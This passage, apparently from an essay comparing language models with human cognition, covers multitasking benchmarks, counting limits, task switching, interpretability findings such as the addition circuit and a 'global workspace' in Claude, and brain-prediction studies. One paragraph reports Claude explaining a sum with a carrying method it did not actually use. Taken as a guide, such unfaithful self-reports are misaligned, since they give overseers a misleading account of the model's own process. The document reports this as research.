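Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of the five models at maths, improved from 58.5 to 73 per cent when it also had to remember words and to 70 per cent when it also had to multiply. The extra instruction may have changed how it set out its working. The other four models' maths scores fell by about 4 per cent when they had to remember words and by about 7 per cent with each of the other two tasks. The averages in the table therefore understate how much a second task usually lowers maths scores.

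Unlike most researchers who test people, Gupta and colleagues scored only the answer to the main problem, so a model that ignored the word count and made up a number would show no drop in performance. The three words to remember stayed in the prompt, so the model only had to copy them. No people took the test, so it can't show whether a model's performance drops as much as a person's.

Leading models are affected too. Gupta and colleagues also had two from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer questions about legal contracts and scientific papers. They scored each answer by how much its wording overlapped with that of a reference answer. When the models also had to answer questions about other documents in the prompt, their scores on the contracts fell by about 9 per cent for GPT-5 and 12 per cent for Claude. Their scores on the papers fell by 31 and 26 per cent.

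Another condition in the benchmark is closer to everyday multitasking. The researchers mixed together the lines of ten maths problems, so that a sentence about Julia's tarts might come between two about someone else's stickers. Accuracy fell from 89.5 to 55.1 per cent, a much larger drop than any second task caused. Part of the drop came from scrambled order, since shuffling the lines only within each problem lowered accuracy to 76.3 per cent. The rest came from having to keep the problems apart, even though every line was labelled with its problem's number.

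Extra text can lower a model's accuracy even when the model doesn't have to do anything with it. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026) separates this effect from the effect of a second task by comparing three conditions. Seven models answered questions about sentences that were presented alone, mixed with sums to ignore, or mixed with sums to solve. In the mixed conditions, the parts of the sums alternated with the words, as in "The 2 cocktail + blended 3 =". Some of the sentences were implausible, such as one in which a cocktail blends a bartender. People under mental load tend to misread such sentences as saying what would normally happen.

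GPT-4o made the same kind of mistake. In four of six sentence types, it did worse on the implausible versions when it had to solve the sums than when it could ignore them. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini showed a similar but very slight effect, with nearly all their answers correct. For the other four models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, the jumbled text lowered accuracy, and solving the sums made no clear difference. Without the condition in which models could ignore the sums, the whole drop would have seemed to come from multitasking.

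Emura and Sugawara gave the same test to 33 people and kept the results of the 14 who met the standards set for the models. Averaged over plausible and implausible sentences, people's accuracy was about 94 per cent on plain sentences, 86 per cent when they ignored the sums and 79 per cent when they solved them. About half of the loss came from the mere presence of the sums. The gap in accuracy between plausible and implausible sentences also grew, from about 3 points to 6, as it did for GPT-4o. This is one of the few comparisons of people and models on the same double task, but with 14 people it is only suggestive, and the researchers ran no statistical tests on the human results.

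### When combining tasks helps

A second task can also raise a model's score. Son, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Inference*, built a benchmark called MTI Bench from 25 compound tasks, each with two or three parts. When the researchers put each part in a separate prompt, a 2023 version of GPT-4 got all the parts right 30.8 per cent of the time. With all the parts in one prompt it did so 42.9 per cent of the time. By the formula above, its dual-task cost was minus 39 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives a gain of 12.4 points, but this compares a score on half of the benchmark with an average over all of it. The two averages differ by 12.1.)

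The researchers suggest that seeing the next part helped the model because it showed what form the previous answer should take. This is consistent with GPT-4's gains, which were about 17 points when one part depended on another and only 7 when the parts were independent. The model also wrote its answers one after another, so it never had to handle two unfinished tasks at once, as the models in the other experiments did.

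Combining tasks did not help every model that Son and colleagues tested. Of the eleven, the larger Llama 2 model roughly doubled its score, but two mid-sized models did worse. These models are old and scored low, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones. The result still shows that the number of tasks in a prompt is a poor guide to how much performance suffers. Whether the tasks inform each other or compete matters more.

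### Losing count

Many long tasks require a running summary that changes with every step. A detective who has eliminated nine of ten suspects, for example, needs to remember all nine. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, looked for the simplest task of this kind and chose counting. They showed models a row of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas in between, and asked how many there were. Each item adds one to the total, which isn't written anywhere in the row.

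They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not. To find it, they asked for the count at one length after another and marked each reply right or wrong. They then chose the length that best separated a range where the model was mostly right from one where it was mostly wrong, so an occasional early mistake does not set the limit.

The median capacity across 205 models was 50 items. The highest was 627, although the test could have gone up to 3,000. As the rows got longer, models were nearly always correct up to the boundary, and then their accuracy typically fell from above 80 per cent to below 20 per cent over a stretch only a tenth as long as their capacity. Many of the wrong answers were round numbers or missed the true count by exactly 100. From the oldest models to the newest, the median capacity rose 1.6-fold while the median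 context window grew about 80-fold, so a model that can take in a long novel may still be unable to count a few lines of identical letters.

How far a model can count depends partly on the symbols used. One leading model counted to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only to 19 when section signs (§) did. However, when Dai and Fan tested 16 models on eleven such formats, differences between models explained 77 per cent of the variation, and the format explained only 6 per cent.

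A chain of thought doesn't generally solve the problem. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with their reasoning switched on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although the typical model wrote 224 times as much text with reasoning on. Their explanation is that a written note helps only if the model can match it to the right part of the prompt. A model can't tick off letters in its prompt as a person with a pencil can, and the note "I have reached the 40th a" doesn't help it find the 41st. Reasoning does help when the running value has a name. In a task where four objects repeatedly swapped places, 12 of 13 models followed more swaps with reasoning on, and the median model followed 4.6 times as many.

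The explanation fits these results, but it leaves out tools. Dai and Fan switched them off, and a model that can run code could count the letters with a single line. In practice, the limit matters only when a model must keep track of something that no simple program can compute, such as how far a long negotiation has drifted from what the client wanted. Nobody has shown that models lose track of such things for the same reason they lose count.

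Some indirect evidence comes from time horizons, which the research organisation METR estimates for each model. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. Among 24 models, those with a larger counting capacity had longer horizons even after Dai and Fan allowed for general capability, with a correlation of 0.74. They found this correlation by screening 66 benchmarks. It still holds after correcting for the number screened, but it was uncertain whether knowing a model's counting capacity improved predictions of its horizon. They describe the link between counting and long tasks as a hypothesis.

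### Counting while doing something else

If counting draws on a capacity that other tasks also need, a second task should lower the count. Dai and Fan tested this on Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash by placing another task before the row of letters. One task was to follow a pointer chain, a list in which each entry gives the next one to look up. Two others were to apply a rule to a row or a grid of digits, such as recolouring some cells, and report a total. The researchers also included two controls that added text but little work: a grid with its answer printed beside it and a passage with an easy question. They ran every condition five times.

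| Second task | Claude Sonnet 5: capacity as a share of counting alone | Gemini 3.7 Flash: capacity as a share of counting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with its answer printed (control) | 93% | 91% |
| Reading question (control) | 90% | 103% |
| Pointer chain | 67% | 93% |
| Rule on a row | 92% | 108% |
| Rule on a grid | 89% | 81% |

Claude's capacity dropped by a third, from about 95 items to 63, when it followed the pointer chain. All five runs gave nearly the same result, and Claude followed the chain correctly every time. Gemini's lowest figure came with the grid rule, but its results varied so much between runs that the difference from the printed grid could easily be chance. No other task lowered either model's count clearly below its controls.

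Dai and Fan rightly call this evidence limited. Only one task per model lowered the count more than the controls did, and that task differed between models. In an earlier set of single runs, the row rule appeared to cut the count by 36 per cent in Gemini and 28 per cent in Claude, but the effect disappeared when they repeated the test. Claude's result is solid, but it does not show that counting and pointer-following share a limited resource. Pointer-following might lower the count in some other way, for example by leaving names and numbers in the context that interfere with it.

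The grid rule shows why researchers should score both tasks. Claude counted about as well as it did with the controls, but it got the grid right only 65 per cent of the time, on grids well within the size it could handle alone. Doing both tasks at once may have hurt its performance only on the grid. People also trade one task off against the other. An experiment that scored only the count would have found no interference.

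### Switching tasks in a conversation

In laboratory experiments, people who alternate between two tasks respond more slowly just after each switch. The closest equivalent for a model is a conversation that changes subject. In a text-only study in 2024, Akash Gupta and colleagues showed that several models were less accurate when the earlier turns of a conversation had been about a different task than when there were no earlier turns.

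Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026) extended this to pictures in *Multimodal Task Interference*. They gave four models a few solved examples of one task followed by a question from another, and compared each model's score with its score when the examples and question came from the same task. Three text examples lowered scores on picture tasks by 16 to 40 per cent, depending on the model. When picture examples came before a text task, the change ranged from a loss of about 6 per cent to a tiny gain. For GPT-4.1-mini, the worst switch from text to pictures was from multiple-choice maths to simple questions about an image, which lowered its score by 63 per cent. The reverse switch lowered its maths score by only 5 per cent.

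These figures probably exaggerate the harm done by switching. Solved examples of a task show a model what kind of answer to give, such as a single word instead of a paragraph. A model that has just seen examples of a different task lacks this help, and the measure counts the resulting loss as interference. This could also explain part of the difference between the two directions, if picture tasks benefit more from examples. A third condition that started from an empty conversation would have shown how much of the loss came from the old task. Kawarada and colleagues found no reliable extra loss when the switch was between a task that needs reasoning and one that does not.

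An earlier task affects a model through the text that remains in its context. The user can remove that influence completely by opening a new conversation, whereas a person who is still thinking about their last meeting has no equivalent way to stop.

### Changing rules and ignoring distraction

Psychologists use several standard tests of executive control. In the Wisconsin card test, participants sort cards by a rule that changes. In the flanker task, they respond to the middle letter of a string and ignore its neighbours. For example, if they must press one key for X or C and another for B or V, the outer letters in BBCBB pull them towards the wrong key.

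de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave text versions of both tests to six open models, with 30 differently worded prompts for each. On the card test the models were right between 27 and 44 per cent of the time, compared with 70 to 80 per cent for people. Seeing more cards under the same rule did not help them, and their accuracy declined as the test went on. On the flanker task they were almost perfect when the neighbours called for the same key as the middle letter. When the neighbours called for the other key, they were right only 40 to 60 per cent of the time. People manage 93 to 96 per cent, and a coin would get 50.

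Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025) came to the opposite conclusion about the card test in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changing the rule each time the model sorted ten cards in a row correctly. Thirty people completed an average of 4.7 such runs in 64 cards. When the models read descriptions of the cards and reasoned step by step, they averaged between 4.6 and 5.0. When they had to answer immediately, none averaged more than 0.5.

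The two studies therefore largely agree when the conditions match. De Langis and colleagues had the models answer without a chain of thought because people take the test under time pressure and respond in about a second. But a second of human thought may not be equivalent to a single forward pass. To find the new rule, the model has to compare its recent choices with the feedback on them, and a chain of thought lets it write down that colour has just failed and try shape next. The large Stroop effect in CogBattery also came from models that mostly had to answer immediately. These results suggest that a model's control over its own behaviour depends heavily on the text it writes as it goes.

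Hao and colleagues rewrote the card test as a game about classifying alien planetary systems, and the models did about as well, so memorised descriptions of the test do not explain their success. The test was harder when the cards were shown as pictures. With reasoning, Claude completed 4.8 runs in this version, but Gemini and GPT-4o completed fewer than three.

Hao and colleagues go too far when they suggest that the models may share something of the brain's architecture for switching rules. They had the models play patients with damaged executive control and saw mistakes that resembled those of real patients, but a model could imitate such mistakes without sharing that architecture.

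### Why tasks interfere

People are bad at doing two things at once, even though the brain has billions of neurons working in parallel. The psychologists Sebastian Musslick and Jonathan Cohen argue that this limit comes from a trade-off in any learning network. A network that uses the same internal representation for several tasks learns new ones faster, because what it learns for one task also helps with the others. But two tasks that need the same representation at the same time interfere with each other.

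Suppose a network has learned to name colours aloud and to press a key according to a written word. These tasks use different inputs and different outputs, so the network should be able to do both at once. It then learns a third task, pressing a key according to colour, and needs much less training because it reuses its existing colour representation. But that representation is now connected to the keys as well as to speech, so when the network does the first two tasks together, the colour can trigger the wrong key press. The third task thus causes interference between the first two even when the network is not being asked to do it. As a network learns more tasks with shared parts, more pairs become impossible to do together.

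On this account, doing one thing at a time is a sensible response to the problem because it lets the brain keep the shared representations that help it learn. Executive control enforces this turn-taking. With enough practice at a particular pair of tasks, the network can build separate routes for them and do both at once. The car-sorting experiment on multitasking by Riesenhuber's group fits this prediction, since weeks of practice moved the sorting out of the prefrontal cortex.

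Language models use the same weights for every task, so their tasks share representations on a very large scale. The theory predicts that two tasks should interfere most when they need the same representations. Some of Gupta and colleagues' results fit this prediction. When the surrounding analogies used the same kind of relation as the target but a different rule, accuracy fell from 52 to 21 per cent. Similar distractors also lowered accuracy on maths by about 8 points. On the chain problems, however, they raised it by 4 points, apparently because the names in the question were enough to identify the right chain. These results are only a rough test of the theory, because the model was supposed to ignore the distractors, not complete them as a second task. Musslick and Cohen also developed the theory with much simpler networks. A language model can avoid some of the interference by writing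 out one task and then the other, much as a person does tasks in turn.

Within one forward pass, however, a model can work on several tasks at once, an ability with no obvious human parallel. In 2024, Zheyang Xiong and colleagues gave models prompts that mixed examples of different tasks. A prompt might pair some countries with their capitals and others with their continents, then end with "France" and no answer. The models divided their probability among the answers to the different tasks, such as Paris and Europe, rather than putting nearly all of it on one. The split roughly matched how many examples of each task the prompt contained. Xiong and colleagues call this task superposition, and they found that larger models could handle more tasks at once in this way.

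Superposition is better described as hedging between readings of an ambiguous request than as doing several tasks at once. A person who hears "bank" may also briefly consider both a river and a building. The model computes several answers in parallel but delivers only one, because it has to pick a single token. Once it has picked "Paris", the text normally continues with capital cities. To show that a single pass can complete two tasks, researchers would need to recover both answers from it.

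### Many copies at once

Developers who want several things done at once usually run more copies of the model. Each copy has its own context, so one copy's task does not take up space in another's. In July 2026, for example, Jarred Sumner described using about 50 workflows to port Bun, the program he created to run JavaScript code. Each workflow was an automated procedure that divided a job among agents and collected their results.

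If this is multitasking, the agents and the software that coordinates them are doing it together. Each agent still handles one piece of work and can lose count or mix up two problems as it would if it ran alone. How much time the copies save depends on how much of the job they can divide. If a fraction p of it can be split evenly among n copies, and the rest has to happen in order, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / n)

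If 50 copies of a model share a job and 90 per cent of the work can be divided among them, the job finishes about 8.5 times as fast as with one copy. If only half the work can be divided, the job finishes about twice as fast, and adding more copies can't make it any faster than twice the original speed. Time spent checking and combining the results reduces both gains.

A company that wants 50 people with its best engineer's skills has to find or train them, which takes years, while a developer can start 50 copies of a model in minutes and stop them when the job is done. But the engineer's colleagues have different training and experience, so they may catch mistakes she misses. If ten reviewers each overlook 30 per cent of the faults in a program, and do so independently, almost no faults get past all ten. Ten copies of one model share the same weights and are likely to overlook many of the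 same faults, so an eleventh copy would help much less than a person or a different model.

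## Comparing what happens inside models and people

To test whether a language model and a person reach an answer in the same way, researchers have to compare the steps between the question and the answer. In a model, they can record every number the network computes and change any of them. In a person, they can record only a small sample of brain activity and alter very little of it.

### Reading a signal and showing that the network uses it

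The simplest tool is a probe. Researchers run a model on many prompts, save the list of numbers it computes at one layer (its activity), and look for a weighted sum of those numbers that tracks something of interest, such as whether the text is in Spanish:

estimate = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The h's are the activity, and the researchers fit the w's and b. If the estimates are accurate on new prompts, the information is present at that layer, but the network may not use it. Similarly, the warmth of a laptop's case shows how hard the processor is working, but the processor doesn't use that warmth.

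Researchers can test whether a network uses a signal by changing the signal and checking whether the answer changes. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They gave the model various tasks involving passages in Spanish and other languages, without naming the language. When the passage was in Spanish, they could read the word "Spanish" from the model's activity about equally well in every task. They then replaced the signal for Spanish with the one for French. Claude now answered French when asked which language the passage was in, and Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Continuing the passage did not depend on the signal they had replaced, so some other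 part of the model's activity must have determined which language it wrote in.

Researchers can also intervene to confirm a step they have inferred from reading a model's activity. In the Dallas example, Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to represent Texas before it named Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) suppressed the signal for Texas and switched on the one for California, and the model answered Sacramento. The model had therefore used the intermediate step, although the researchers also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin that ran alongside it.

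Interventions have limits too. If changing a signal inside a network changes its answer, the signal matters, but an artificial signal can push the network into a state it would never reach by itself. If the answer stays the same, another route through the network may have produced it instead.

*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) says that swapping one thought for another in this way remains "a dream for neuroscientists". To compare models with people, researchers mostly use a third method. They give both the same sentences, fit weights that predict the recorded brain activity from the model's activity, and test the predictions on sentences not used in the fitting. Accurate predictions show that the two kinds of activity vary together but can't show that they result from the same steps, so the evidence about people is weaker than the evidence about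 models.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A single unit in a language model usually has many unrelated functions, which makes its activity hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network, with 30 million units called features, to imitate parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most of these features respond to one recognisable thing. The researchers traced which features activated which others, then tested their account by changing the corresponding activity in Claude itself.

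Researchers found two paths running at the same time when a language model added 36 and 59. On one path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activated one for a sum ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum.

Numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart, so the two paths together single out the right answer whenever

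|estimate − true sum| < 5

Here the estimate is 3 too low, which is close enough. In the column method, carrying a 1 raises the tens from 8 to 9. Neither of Claude's paths carries a 1, because the rough estimate already covers the whole sum.

Like most schoolchildren, Claude has memorised the sums of single digits. Both Claude and people also estimate. A shopper who buys items for £36 and £59, for example, may notice at once that the total is a bit over £90. But a person would normally estimate first and calculate afterwards, while Claude does both within one forward pass.

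The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no written sum. In a list of references, Claude had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The journal was founded in 1960, so finding the answer, 1995, again requires adding 36 and 59. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998, as we would expect if the feature supplies the last digit, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

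The researchers say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to publish the successes. The addition case therefore shows that a model can work in this way, but not how much of its other processing is as easy to follow.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something similar in three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They describe a model's activity for a number a as

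h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The first of the nine values grows steadily with the number. The other eight form four pairs, each a cosine and a sine, which give positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. A point that circles while moving steadily forward traces a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. C is a table of fitted weights that converts the nine values into the thousands of values that make up the network's activity.

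A network that stores numbers this way can add them by turning the dials. On the dial of 10, the number 36 sits at 0.6 of a turn and 59 at 0.9. Together they make 1.5 turns, which leaves the hand at 0.5, so the sum ends in 5. On the dial of 100, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn make 0.95.

To check that the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one sum and recorded its activity for the first number. They pasted this activity into a run on a different sum and measured how much it raised the score of the original answer. At the best layer, the real activity raised the score by 8.34, and a reconstruction from the helix raised it by 7.21, or 86 per cent as much. A standard statistical summary of the activity raised it by 6.13, and a formula that used powers of the number instead of the dials raised it by only 3.09. Removing the helix from the activity harmed performance about as much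 as removing all of the activity.

The account is still incomplete. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the network combines the two numbers through the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

but they could not isolate this step. The helix did worse than the statistical summary on integer division, multiplication and simple equations. It also explained less in Llama, which got 98 per cent of the 10,000 sums right, than in GPT-J, which got 80.5 per cent. The most accurate of the three models is therefore the one that the helix explains least well.

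The helix is also less strange than it sounds, because decimal digits follow the same pattern, as Kantamneni and Tegmark point out, with periods of 10, 100 and so on. The last wheel of a car's mileage counter, for example, turns once every ten miles and the next once every hundred. Broadly, people and these models both keep track of a number's last digit separately from its size, but they combine the parts differently. A person who adds in columns has to carry, while a network that adds by rotation does not.

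### What models and people report about their own methods

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. Claude replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. When the researchers traced its activity in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before. They think the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to do sums through a separate process, so its explanations need not match its calculations.

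People also give false accounts of their own thinking. Dehaene and Naccache mention choice blindness, which Petter Johansson and colleagues demonstrated in 2005. Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Most did not notice the switch, and many explained a choice they had not made.

According to Dehaene and Naccache, people's reports are more trustworthy for slow, step-by-step thinking. Someone who adds 36 and 59 in columns can usually say truthfully that they carried a 1. But Claude did the sum in a single pass, so the best human comparison may be something as fast as recognising a friend's face, which people do without knowing how. Misreporting is therefore a weak reason to call a model alien, though it does justify disregarding a model's own explanation as evidence that its process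 matches a person's.

### Whether separate systems converge

If training pushes different networks towards the same internal arrangement, brains might have arrived at it too. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a strong version of this idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from.

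Huh and colleagues' main test used pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption, the other captions that a language model represented most similarly. The alignment score was the average overlap between these two sets of neighbours. Better language models had higher scores, but the highest was only about 0.16 out of 1, meaning that on average fewer than two in ten neighbours matched. They left open whether this counts as strong alignment.

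Later tests have supported part of the hypothesis. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues translated text representations from one model into those of another without any matched examples, which would hardly be possible if the models arranged meanings in unrelated ways. In 2026, Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores simply because they are larger. Once they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall arrangement disappeared, but networks trained on text and on images still had similar close neighbours for each item. For example, both may place a wolf near a dog but differ in how far they place either from a teapot.

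These studies compare networks with one another, and the networks learn from data that people produced. A person wrote each caption after looking at the picture, so some of the agreement could reflect human habits of description. Researchers need brain recordings to compare the networks with people directly.

### Predicting brain activity from models

In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with brain recordings from people reading or hearing language. The best models predicted nearly all the explainable variation in some of the recordings, and models that were better at predicting the next word tended to predict the recordings better. This seemed to suggest that the brain also works by predicting the next word.

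A 2024 reanalysis by Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues showed that such scores can depend on how researchers divide the recordings between fitting and testing. Brain activity changes slowly, so recordings made close together in time resemble each other. If the recordings are divided at random, a predictor can do well using only information about which ones were made close together. In some of the standard datasets, such a predictor did better than the language models.

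In *Path to Intelligence*, Ngo, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for a match outside language. Patients with electrodes implanted in their brains pressed a button when a target changed colour, which happened either 0.5 or 1.5 seconds after it appeared. The researchers converted each trial into text, with one entry for every 10 milliseconds and words marking the start, the cue and the button press. After one example trial, a language model's predicted reaction times were typically wrong by about 270 milliseconds. After six examples, the error fell to about 60 milliseconds.

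The researchers then fitted a mapping from the model's activity to the brain recordings. They found the moments at which each kind of activity best distinguished trials with a short delay from those with a long one, and counted how often the two moments were close together. Some of these matches would occur by chance. If two moments fall at random within a stretch of length L, the probability that they are less than d apart is

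1 − (1 − d/L)²

The table gives this probability in brackets after each observed share.

| Part of the trial | Less than 50 ms apart | Less than 150 ms apart | Less than 250 ms apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–1,500 ms | 29% (19%) | 71% (51%) | 85% (75%) |
| 1,500–2,500 ms | 14% (10%) | 21% (28%) | 50% (44%) |
| 2,500–3,500 ms | 7% (10%) | 14% (28%) | 42% (44%) |

The matches are consistently more frequent than chance only in the first part of the trial, and in the last part they are less frequent. Even the early agreement is hard to interpret, because the text marked the same events that the patients' brains were responding to. Ngo and colleagues also call their mapping linear, but part of it is a network with several layers, which can normally learn more complicated relations. The study tries to extend the method beyond language, but it provides little evidence that models and brains prepare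 for an event in the same way.

### A global workspace in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues report a closer resemblance between models and people in how information becomes available for deliberate thought. They started from the global workspace theory of consciousness. According to this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel without our awareness, and we become conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, where many of these processes can use it. We can then talk about it, keep it in mind and reason with it.

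The researchers looked for signals in Claude that the model could put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in its activity would affect the activity in the final layer, and averaged the result over many positions in 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂(final activity) / ∂(activity at this layer)

Multiplying a layer's activity by J and converting the result into word scores gives a list of words that this activity tends to make the model output, immediately or later. Averaging over many texts removes effects specific to one text. Gurnee and colleagues call the signals they found this way the J-space.

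Claude uses these signals to reason as well as to prepare words for output. When Claude had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-space contained "spider", although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new word 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

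Different tasks can also use the same signal. After the researchers replaced the signal for "France" with the one for "China", the model answered questions about the capital, the language and the continent correctly for China. They tried 192 such swaps with countries, months, animals and numbers, and 76 succeeded, or 101 when they doubled the strength. The theory predicts that different tasks can use the contents of the workspace, but nearly half of the swaps failed even at double strength.

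The J-space accounts for at most about 10 per cent of the variation in a layer's activity, but it has a disproportionate effect on reasoning. In a further test, the researchers used an ordinary probe to find the signal for each intermediate step, then split that signal into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28 per cent of cases, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers prevented it from affecting the J-space. Most of the signal found by the probe therefore had little direct influence on the answer.

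When the researchers suppressed the strongest J-space signals, Claude could still write fluently, judge whether a text was positive or negative, and answer factual multiple-choice questions. Under the heaviest suppression, its accuracy on questions with an intermediate step fell almost to zero. Its performance on arithmetic problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because the text then held information that the J-space would otherwise have had to hold.

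The J-space has limited capacity, as the theory would predict. It usually holds about 25 active words at once, but many of them describe the same idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, at any point the J-space held only about six of the words read so far, and only one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache put the usual estimate for human working memory at three or four items.

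The brain also tends to settle on one interpretation as information enters the workspace. To test for this in Claude, Gurnee and colleagues blended the inputs for two countries in varying proportions. The early layers reflected the proportions smoothly, but from about 38 per cent of the way through the network, the layers settled on one country.

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that Claude has every part of the architecture the theory describes. In the brain, specialised processes compete to enter the workspace and receive its contents through feedback loops. Claude has no clearly separate processes of this kind, and information moves in only one direction within a forward pass. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. Their method finds only signals that correspond to single tokens, and they could not interpret every list of words it produced.

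Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects invited responses from outside experts. Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark. They helped develop global workspace theory, so they know it well but also have a stake in the result. Hugging Face's *J-Space* includes a small reproduction on an open model, but most of the evidence so far comes from Anthropic's experiments on its own models.

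The resemblance might also come from a need that many information-processing systems share, more than from anything specific to brains. A computer processor, for example, has a few registers, small stores whose contents nearly any instruction can use. Any system that has to apply many operations to the same intermediate result would benefit from something similar. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a shared format is useful because a network can write a result once and use it in many places. If so, brains and models would each have developed a workspace because both need to reuse results. That would still be a real similarity in how they process information, but only at a coarse level of description.

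### Language and reasoning in the brain

Other brain research points to differences. A 2026 study in *Nature Neuroscience* found that the brain does less next-word prediction at the boundaries between phrases, such as the one after "nurse" in "The tired nurse drank her coffee". A language model's training, by contrast, penalises a bad prediction there in the same way as anywhere else.

Words at the start of a phrase are often harder to predict, and a model's probabilities will also be more spread out there. The finding shows a difference in process only if the brain's prediction drops by more than this uncertainty would explain. Even so, the finding weakens the argument from the brain recordings, because a model's activity could help predict brain activity during much of a sentence without the brain doing the same thing as the model at every word.

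In people, language and reasoning also depend on largely separate parts of the brain. The areas that respond strongly to sentences respond little when people do arithmetic or solve logic problems. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language through brain damage, can still do sums and play chess. In a 2024 review of this evidence, Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues concluded that mastery of language and the ability to think are different skills, so fluent text is poor evidence that a model can reason.

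A language model's designers don't set aside a region for reasoning, but training might create a division between reasoning and language similar to the one in people. Suppressing the J-space damaged Claude's multi-step reasoning but left its language largely intact, which resembles one half of the human pattern. Nobody has shown the other half, a model that reasons well after losing its language. The J-space consists of signals for words and parts of words, which suggests that Claude's reasoning is more closely tied to language than a person's. This is uncertain, because a method that looks for words would miss reasoning that takes some other form.

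The best-supported similarities are in the general organisation of processing. Like people, Claude can find an unstated fact and use it in a further step, and it makes a small part of its information available to many tasks. The specific procedures often differ, as they do in addition, and a forward pass has no equivalent of the feedback loops that keep a thought active in the brain. Models may also organise meanings somewhat as people do, but the evidence from brain recordings is too weak to establish this.

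## Testing for intelligence that is not like ours

Claude adds 36 and 59 in an unfamiliar way, but a schoolchild can get the same answer. This makes Claude alien only in the weak sense, because the strong sense also requires it to do something that people cannot.

### Three tests

Speed and breadth of knowledge are easy to mistake for alien intelligence. A model that summarises a thousand-page contract in a minute does what a lawyer could do in a week. Few people, if any, could answer questions on Hungarian tax law, organic chemistry and Byzantine coins, but a panel of specialists could. Odd mistakes, such as losing count of a row of letters, show that a system differs from people, but they are not evidence of intelligence.

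Three tests help to exclude these cases. The result test checks whether the system does better than the best people, including teams of specialists with plenty of time. The method test checks whether it succeeded in a way that people do not use. The learning test checks whether people can learn the method once they have seen it. If they learn it within months, it was already within their reach and they had merely missed it. A method that the best specialists still could not follow after years of study would be much stronger evidence of an alien intelligence.

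A system with no intelligence can still outperform people by a method that nobody uses or can learn. Programs have worked out the best move in every chess position with seven or fewer pieces by calculating backwards from the end of the game. Some of the forced wins take more than 500 moves, and grandmasters cannot find a plan in them. But the programs have only filled in a table for a small part of one game. The tests are therefore useful only together with the requirement that an alien intelligence be broad.

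### Go and chess

The clearest cases come from programs that play board games, which are not language models. AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, searched through possible continuations using neural networks that suggested moves and evaluated positions. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game, which it won, looked like a mistake to some professional commentators. AlphaGo had been trained on human games before it played against itself, and it estimated the chance that a person would choose this move at about one in 10,000.

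A rare move is not necessarily alien. Lee's own 78th move, which AlphaGo had also rated at about one in 10,000, helped him win the fourth game. Professionals soon studied and copied AlphaGo's style, so it was not beyond human reach either. In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, the players made better decisions and tried more new moves.

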